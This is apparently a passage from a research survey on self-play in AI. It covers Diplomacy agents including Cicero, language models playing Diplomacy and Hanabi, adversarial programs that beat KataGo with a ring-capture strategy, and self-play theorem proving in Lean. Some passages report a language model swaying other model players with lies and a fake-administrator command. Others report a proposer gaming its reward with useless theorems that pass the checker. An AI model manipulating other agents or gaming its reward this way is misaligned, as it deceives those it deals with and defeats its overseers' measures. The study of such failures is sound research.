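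Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It resembles AlphaZero, but its search looks only one turn ahead and estimates an equilibrium, since all players move at once. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so a network proposes candidates and the program tries small changes to them.

DORA first learned a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. It won 87% of 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But DORA had not reached the ideal that the guarantee describes, since a program trained specifically to beat it won more than 85% of their games.

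In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of an agent against six copies of another. If the agents were equally strong, each player would average a score of 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that combines search with what it learned from human games.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
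| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | First DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The human-like program scored almost nothing against six DORAs, but a single DORA did only slightly worse than average among human-like programs. A more likely explanation than lack of skill is that each training run found its own way of cooperating, because two DORAs from separate runs also did badly when they played together. The agent that started from human play learned by much the same method, and its results with SearchBot suggest that the starting point largely determines which conventions an agent learns.

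DORA could still compete among human-like players. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained to imitate more than 150,000 human games. DipNet is weaker than SearchBot, so enough tactical skill can make up for unfamiliar conventions.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

Starting from human play isn't enough by itself, because further self-play can drift away from it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that penalizes this drift. Each player i maximizes

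U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected result, π_−i stands for everyone else's policies, and τ_i is a fixed policy trained to imitate people. The last term measures how far the player's policy is from the imitation:

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

It is zero when the two are identical, and λ scales the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected result of action a, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

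Suppose people choose plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10% of the time. If the plans are equally good, the formula keeps those probabilities whatever λ is, so the player follows the human convention. Now suppose plan B is better by 0.1. With λ = 1, its probability rises only from 10% to 11%. With λ = 0.1 it rises to 23%, and with λ = 0.01 the player chooses plan B almost every time.

AlphaStar's training had a similar penalty, mainly to preserve a wide range of strategies. In Diplomacy, the penalty also helps the agent predict its partners. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used it throughout self-play to train two agents called Diplodocus. During search, each agent models the players as having different values of λ, with some sticking closely to human habits. It then chooses its own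 move using a small λ, which puts most of the weight on the expected result.

Four agents each played 50 test games, for a total of 200. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

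BRBot was trained to do as well as possible against an imitation of human players. Each score has a standard error of three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. But the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so self-play from scratch produced an ordinary player among these competitors.

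### What Cicero added with language

Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately before each turn. Meta had 125,261 human games to train it on. About 40,000 of them included messages, nearly 13 million in all.

For each turn, Cicero goes through several steps:

1. An imitation model predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far.
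2. A version of piKL adjusts these predictions, since players may break a promise when it benefits them.
3. The program picks its own orders and a set of orders that it would like the other player to give. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of plans an "intent".
4. A language model writes a message that fits the intent. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with an ally's support, the message might ask for that support.
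5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

The program repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message. If an enemy agrees to a truce, for example, the predictions change and Cicero can withdraw its units. But if the enemy asks Cicero to leave its own territory undefended, the search rules this out because the expected result is too poor.

Self-play trained only the strategic part of Cicero. Simulating whole conversations would have taken too much computation, so the self-play games had no messages, and a penalty like the one in Diplodocus kept the moves close to human ones. The language model learned from internet text and then from people's messages. Cicero is therefore evidence that self-play can improve the planning behind a negotiation, but it is little evidence of whether self-play can teach negotiation itself.

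Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league and had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. This put it in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes for each negotiation, which probably made the program's occasional contradictions harder to notice. Cicero modeled only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might build or damage a relationship over the whole game.

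*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, so its skill with language may not have been decisive.

### Language models at the same games

Unlike DORA, general-purpose language models start with many human conventions learned from text. Duffy and colleagues had such models play full Diplomacy with no special training. Even models with 24 billion parameters could finish a game, and larger ones generally did better. All the opponents were language models too, so the scores don't show how the models would do against people.

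One of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that the scores would carry over to games against people. A model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile players, all run by a small model, Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best of these and shifted the players' attitudes more than twice as far. People probably wouldn't fall for such a command, but self-play between such models would reward it.

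Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy without messages between players. DipNet played the training games, and a piKL search evaluated the moves. The model learned to choose orders for one unit at a time, which made the huge number of combinations manageable. In a pool of programs, it scored 23.0%, against 20.8% for Cicero, with an estimated 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. The comparison included no human players, and none of the programs used search. Xu and colleagues leave self-play for future work.

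*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. None of the models is among the strongest now available. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, less than experienced people or specialized programs. But the models seemed to work together better than separately trained self-play agents do. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok 3 Mini 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. If the two models had used clashing private signals, the score would have fallen. This is only one pair of models, but the result is what one would expect if both had picked up similar conventions from human writing.

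Dizdarević and colleagues found less reassuring results with human-like partners. In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt explained the partners' conventions. In three-player games, it scored more than 14 with or without the explanation. That beat every other method they tested with three players, but they did not test off-belief learning in that setting.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model on a language model's ratings of the moves available in o3's games. The small model's Hanabi score rose from about 5 to 12. Its success rate also rose, from about 61% to 72%, on a different cooperative task in which ten players who can't communicate must choose numbers that add up to a hidden target. This is evidence that cooperative skill can transfer, but not that self-play produces it, because the small model learned from o3's games rather than its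 own.

### Tasks that depend on how people respond

Teaching, negotiating and explaining resemble these games because the result depends on what another person understands and does. A simulator that applies the rules perfectly is not enough, because it doesn't predict the person. A copy of the learner is a poor substitute for that person, and the learner can score highly with its copy but still do badly with people. Of the methods tried so far, the most successful with real people used a large record of human behaviour and kept self-play close to that behaviour.

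Off-belief learning shows that such a record isn't always necessary. However, Hanabi's rules fix what a hint literally means, and a learner can rely on that meaning. English words mean what they do only because people use them that way, so a learner that started from nothing would have no reason to arrive at the same meanings.

The comparison also has limits in the other direction. Proofs and computer programs don't depend on a partner's habits, because a checker applies the same rules whoever wrote them. Language models start from human text, so they risk drifting away from human conventions rather than never finding them. Most of these experiments also paired fixed policies with strangers for a single game. People who work with a system for months can learn its habits, ask what its output means and correct it, which neither Hanabi's hints nor Diplomacy's secret orders allow.

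## KataGo and the programs trained to beat it

Go has no hidden information and no partners, and programs have taught themselves to play it far better than people do. Yet some of these programs lose to opponents that most amateurs could beat. Researchers discovered this in 2022 by training programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their results show that a program can beat every human player and still be easy to exploit. Being hard to exploit is also different from playing perfectly, which means choosing a best move in every position.

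A program's exploitability is how much worse it does against its worst possible opponent than perfect play would do. For a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game, it is

v − min_{π₂} u₁(π, π₂)

where u₁ is the program's average result and v is the average result under perfect play. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take turns starting, so that v is 1/2. A program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent then has an exploitability of at least 0.47, when the maximum is 0.5. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero. Beating every human sets no such limit, because people may never try the moves that expose a weakness.

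### How the attackers learned

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and anyone can download its code and networks. It trains much as AlphaZero did, with additions that speed up learning, such as predicting which player will end up owning each point on the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time, which had learned from about 57 million games. They estimate that it was already superhuman when it searched just over 128 simulations per move.

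The attacker was a much smaller network that started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would, but the attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict which moves KataGo was likely to play. The researchers therefore needed a copy of KataGo that they could run as often as they liked, though the attacker had no access to its weights.

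The attacker started as a random network, which would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once it reached the final network, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attacker won by exploiting the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while a few of the attacker's stones still stood inside its territory. Two human players would have agreed those stones were dead and removed them, but the computer rules gave KataGo no points for that area. KataGo had trained under those rules, although the win still looks like a technicality. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

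The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could easily save its stones, usually by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

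| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo defend against these programs, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions where it had made its losing mistake, it still chose a losing move every time.

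Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues revised this to 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more computation than Wang and colleagues had assumed.

### A strategy that people can copy

One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned the strategy. Playing without a computer's help, the expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest available on a popular Go server. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone.

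The attacker itself plays badly. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games it had a beginner's rating. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker, which makes a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Very strong Go players had previously seemed to fit into a single ranking from weakest to strongest.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. People using the ring strategy have beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the commercial program FineArt. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations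 per move.

### Why self-play left the gap

Self-play can correct an overrated move because a program that keeps playing the move loses more often than it predicted. This works only if the position comes up in training and the opponent punishes the mistake.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about defending Go programs, KataGo's developer explained that self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well but produces too few rings of this kind for the network to learn them. What the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. An attacker needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges, and rings vary a great deal, for example in size, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many empty points each group has left.

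The second requirement can fail even when a ring appears. The opponent uses the same network, so it is likely to misjudge the ring too and miss the chance to capture it. The ring's owner may then win, and training on that result would reinforce the mistake. The opponent is also unlikely to discover the attack by chance, because the strategy takes dozens of preparatory moves that look poor, and a small amount of random exploration would seldom produce them all in one game.

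### Three defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first only 0.08% of its self-play games started from them, but within months the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when it used a moderate search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

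Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks like KataGo's, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. For the third defence, the researchers therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

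| Defended program | Its simulations per move | New attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

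All but one of these attackers captured rings. The exception, in the first row, got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it could not take a stone back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo's developer found that the network made the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the rule was in force. The choice of version almost never affects the result of a game, so the network had probably learned to ignore it.

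The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of its games when the program used 4,096 simulations. But the nine rounds also left the program weaker than the undefended KataGo it started from, to which it lost 66% of its games.

The last row is weaker evidence that attacks need little computation. The transformer had much less training than KataGo, and its attacker's total includes the computation used to train the original attacker. The attacker's further training alone took about 73% as much computation as the transformer's training. The result does show that the weakness can occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because the learner's only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. They did not test a league of varied opponents like AlphaStar's, which might expose more weaknesses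 during training.

They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, but finding new attacks takes a lot. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Faster ways of finding weaknesses could therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly and does not need to train an attacker to find them.

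Recent work has also found fragile self-play programs outside Go, though under a different kind of attack. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to programs that had learned small poker games and other games by self-play. Removing carefully chosen moves did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as removing random ones in one family of poker games, and longer training did not restore the programs' results. KataGo's attackers, by contrast, could only play legal moves.

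### Perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full-sized Go board, so researchers can't count all of KataGo's mistakes. They can count a program's mistakes in smaller games that a computer can solve exactly. Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp for *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) and compared the programs' moves with a perfect solver's.

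In Chomp, two players take turns removing squares from a rectangular grid. Each move removes a square together with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the top-left corner loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. AlphaZero made no mistakes from winning positions in the test games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards. Other rectangles have no such simple rule, and on those AlphaZero often made a mistake on the first move.

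Kong and colleagues then gave the program extra help during training by adding a term to AlphaZero's loss:

l_total = l_policy + l_value − λ Σ_a q(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and q puts nearly all its weight on the solver's best moves. λ sets how much the solver's output counts. Each row of the table covers 60 games a program played against itself.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Moves that matched the solver |
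|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 0 | 78.5% |
| Connect Four | With solver's help | 0 | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | AlphaZero | 0 | 60.9% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver's help | 34 | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | AlphaZero | 0 | 47.4% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver's help | 60 | 100% |

Kong and colleagues describe AlphaZero's unaided play as strong but imperfect. That description fits Connect Four better than the larger Chomp board, where more than half of AlphaZero's moves were wrong. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so some of the moves that differed from the solver's may not have changed who won.

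Even the perfect score on the 10-by-11 board covers only positions that came up in the program's own games. In 35 positions the researchers reached by random moves, the program chose a best move 29 times. An opponent able to steer it into one of the other six might beat it.

The experiment also suggests that self-play can hide mistakes. In Connect Four, the solver judged 814 positions from AlphaZero's games to be lost for the player about to move. That player still won from 117 of them because its opponent, a copy of itself, failed to take advantage. These were test games played after training, but if the same thing happens in training games, the network learns to treat lost positions as wins.

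Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that AlphaZero-style programs also struggle with Nim, in which players take counters from several piles and whoever takes the last one wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, the player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. A difference of one counter can therefore change which player is winning, and neural networks have difficulty learning this kind of odd-or-even rule from noisy results.

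### When a rare weakness matters

One reply is that KataGo is still a strong player. 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it by two games to one in July 2026. But Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Even with these advantages, Shin lost the first game. He won the second by protecting the lead the extra stones gave him.

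The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by ordinary play, while an expert who knew the ring strategy could give an earlier KataGo program nine stones and win. Both results accurately measure KataGo's strength, but against different kinds of opponent.

Suppose a program misjudges a position that comes up in one ordinary game in 100,000. It will lose at most that share of its ordinary games because of the weakness, which hardly affects its rating, but it may lose nearly every game to an opponent that can bring the position about at will. The reply therefore holds when nobody is looking for the weakness and a rare failure does little harm. People who use KataGo to review their games are in this situation, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses in the three years before their attack.

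The reply fails when someone can practise against a fixed copy of the program and has something to gain from beating it. It also fails when the program is used in a setting where the rare positions are common, or where a single failure could do serious harm. Frequent updates offer some protection, since the researchers had to retrain their attacker for each new version of KataGo. But an attack can carry over from one program to another, so keeping a program's code and weights private does not remove the risk.

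## AlphaProof and self-play in formal mathematics

Self-play left a weakness in KataGo because its opponent misjudged the same positions and didn't punish its mistakes. Formal mathematics doesn't need an opponent to expose mistakes because a program checks every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof used this checking to apply AlphaZero's method to mathematics, and in 2024 it helped achieve a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But without an opponent to match the system's level, problems of suitable difficulty have to come from somewhere else. AlphaProof got most of its problems from people. Later systems trained a language model to write them, which helped, but the model also learned to write useless problems that got past the checker because it only verifies proofs.

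### How Lean turns a proof into a game

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, each of which carries out a step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean determines which goals are still open after each tactic, and that a proof is correct once no goals remain. The tactic "sorry" closes a goal without proving it, so it is useful in a draft but must not appear in a finished proof.

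*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes how AlphaProof treats this process as a game. A position is Lean's list of open goals, with the facts available for proving each one, and a move is a tactic. The book's example is the theorem that every natural number is even or odd. The table shows one way to finish the proof.

| Moves | Goals still open |
|---|---|
| 1. Call the number n | n is even or odd |
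| 2. Use induction on n | (a) 0 is even or odd; (b) if k is even or odd, so is k + 1 |
| 3–4. In (a), choose "even" and check that 0 = 0 + 0 | (b) |
| 5. Split (b) into two cases | (b1) k is even; (b2) k is odd |
| 6–7. In (b1), choose "odd" for k + 1 and do the algebra | (b2) |
| 8–9. In (b2), choose "even" for k + 1 and do the algebra | none |

Winning means reaching the last row. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts. In the example, two moves come before the first split. Goal (a) then takes two more. Goal (b) takes one move to split into two cases and two more to close each case, so its longest branch has three moves. The score is therefore −(2 + 3) = −5, although the whole proof has nine moves. A proof has to close every goal, so the search works first on the one it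 rates as hardest.

Lean thus provides an exact simulator that can restart from any position and an exact win signal, but two of the other conditions for self-play are missing. Random moves eventually end a game of Go, but random tactics almost never prove an interesting theorem, so an untrained learner would get almost no reward. Theorems also don't get harder as the learner improves, unlike an opponent that is a copy of the learner. A solver that trains on a fixed list of theorems will eventually prove some of them every time and others never, and it will learn nothing more from either kind.

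### The limits of an exact checker

Checking matters because language models often write convincing proofs that are wrong or beside the point. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), DeepMind graded 200 AI-written solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct".

But Lean checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one the mathematician had in mind. Tsoukalas and colleagues found this with two Erdős problems about the "density" of a set of numbers. Their system proved both using the usual definition, and it then became clear that one should have specified "lower density" and the other "upper density". The system then solved the corrected versions. A separate program also had to check that the system had not altered the theorem or added an axiom that made the proof trivial.

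### Where AlphaProof got its problems

People had written few proofs in Lean but a great many problems in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company built a supply of Lean problems by training a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million Lean statements, or about 80 for each original problem.

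An inaccurate translation can still be useful, because AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, and Lean can check either result. If a mistranslation turns a true theorem into a false one, AlphaProof can practice by trying to disprove it.

According to Chen and Jiang, the system got past the lack of reward under random play by training its network before reinforcement learning began. The network first learned from a large collection of code and mathematical text, then imitated steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. As in AlphaZero, the network suggests moves and estimates the final score, and a tree search uses both. Each move is a tactic, a piece of text that can mention any formula or known theorem, so the search can't consider every possible move and instead tries a sample of the network's suggestions. Every proof or disproof that Lean accepts becomes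 training data for the network.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest, working on variations of each problem until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), summarising an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli in an online forum, mentions versions restricted to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit. A solver that always fails on the full problem may sometimes solve the version for even numbers, and what it learns from those successes may carry over to the original.

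Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a fixed Gemini model, not the part of the system that learned, wrote the variations DeepMind calls "self-generated". AlphaProof is at most a partial case of self-play, because it relied on a million human problems and a problem-writing model that never improved. It does show that AlphaZero's combination of search and learning can work outside games.

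### The 2024 Olympiad

The Olympiad is a contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

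Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The two systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, so they did not achieve their score under contest conditions. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Some Olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. One 2024 problem, for example, asked for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and the only such pair was (1, 1). *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on a Lean forum, includes a passage from DeepMind's later *Nature* article that describes how the team found these answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidates, using a programming tool and examples that people had written, and the correct answer was among them for every problem of this kind. The answers therefore came from a language model rather than from search or self-play, though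 AlphaProof still had to prove them, which is usually the harder part.

### Training a model to set the problems

A fixed problem-writer can't adjust as the solver improves. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) used one language model to both propose and prove theorems. The model learned to propose by training on its earlier theorems that it could now barely prove, so its proposals became harder as it got better at proving. After generating 51.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the system could prove 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems. The previous best was 13.1%, from training the prover only on its own successful proofs of existing statements.

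STP still drew on human mathematics, because its proposer wrote variations on theorems from a collection. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's proposals tended to concentrate on a few topics, however varied the starting theorems were.

Other systems have come closer to starting without human examples, as AlphaZero did. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes Minimo, in which both the proposer and the prover learn from scratch. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that began with only axioms and rules of inference and built a library of useful theorems for later proofs. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some human-written problems. These systems show that learning without human examples is possible in formal mathematics, but they have not come close to AlphaZero's dominance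 in board games.

Self-play theory is less useful here than in games. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* points out that most existing analysis concerns opponents, whereas a proposer and a prover cooperate. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games has no counterpart in this setting.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues wanted to find out whether self-play could keep improving for much longer than in earlier experiments. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), tries to solve as many theorems as possible from a fixed list of targets. It uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. The copies act as proposer, solver and guide. Each round has four steps:

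1. For every target not yet solved, the proposer reads the target and writes a related theorem that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in half of its attempts or fewer.
4. The guide scores each new theorem, and the proposer trains on a reward that combines this score with the solve rate.

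Only the proposer and solver learn during these rounds. The proposer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the solve rate, R_solve is 1 − s. It drops to 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the round. The guide's score is

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much the new theorem would help with the target. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and rates how complex the theorem's conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the guide's total score is 0.

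Suppose the proposer writes five theorems, none of them among the easiest 30%:

| Proposed theorem | Successes in 8 attempts | R_solve | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and simply stated | 2 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Just as useful, but easier | 6 | 0.25 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 1.75 |
| Loosely related and cluttered | 1 | 0.875 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1.75 |
| A chain of unrelated "or" clauses | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
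| Useful, but too hard for the solver | 0 | 0 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0 |

Without the guide, the cluttered theorem and the chain of "or" clauses would receive the highest rewards. R_solve is highest for a theorem that the solver proves only once, so it favours harder problems than a rule that aims for a solve rate of one half. That makes it especially prone to rewarding difficulty unrelated to the target.

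### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

The targets were 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, which other researchers had translated automatically into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed those that existing provers could prove easily. They also removed a theorem if a prover could prove its negation, or if GPT-5 mini classified it as impossible to prove because of a translation error.

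They compared SGS with the best of three ordinary reinforcement learning methods. This one trained the solver in the same way but gave it only the targets. To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted the curve

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the number of proof attempts so far, R_C is the share of targets solved at least once, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the level the curve approaches, C_mid marks its midpoint, and B sets how steeply it rises. For SGS, A was 67.1%, 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. SGS passed the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds.

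Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of the target theorems in 4 million attempts. SGS solved almost 10% of these in 8 million. This comparison somewhat overstates SGS's advantage, because SGS had twice as many attempts and because only theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to solve were counted, which guaranteed that method a score of zero. The steady gap between the two methods' curves is better evidence of SGS's advantage.

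After 200 rounds, the small model had also solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and the large model only four. All these figures count theorems that the system practised on, so they show that self-play helped it work through a fixed list but don't show whether its skill would transfer to new theorems.

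### What happened without each part

Bailey and colleagues then ran versions of the system with parts missing. All of them trained the solver in the same way.

| Version | Proposer reads a target | Proposer learns | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Levels off at 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Levels off at 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than both, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
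| No targets | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the proposer's theorems gradually became absurd. Eventually, more than 80% of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. Such a statement is true if any one of its alternatives is true, so it is probably easy to write, but the solver still has to work out which alternative to prove. The proposer produced many more theorems of suitable difficulty than it did in the full system, but the solver learned less from them.

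The theorems were true and the proofs Lean accepted were correct. An exact checker can prevent false successes, but it doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving. The decline began only after about 4 million attempts, so a shorter experiment could have missed it.

The guide's effect on the final result is less certain than its effect on the theorems. It raised the estimated limit by 1.6 percentage points, but refitting the curve to random halves of the data typically moved that limit by about 1.1 points. The guide also contained much human judgement, since Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules after a long trial run in which they checked the proposer's theorems for flaws. They expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful practice will change as the solver improves.

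Freezing the proposer avoided the decline, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the proposer tended to write, which left fewer and fewer to learn from. AlphaProof's problem-writer was also fixed and could in principle run into the same limit, though it had to help with only one problem at a time.

The version without targets did worst. Its proposer learned to write many difficult theorems, but they didn't help the solver prove the target problems. Even a proposer that was given the targets but never updated was more useful. Much of the benefit of SGS therefore seems to come from using problems that people chose to guide what the proposer writes.

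The solver can also cause a collapse. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a popular method that compares each attempt with the group average, it soon wrote nearly the same proof every time. Most solve rates then moved to 0 or 1, which give the proposer no reward, and the proposer stopped learning. Self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

### A proposer that learned to copy

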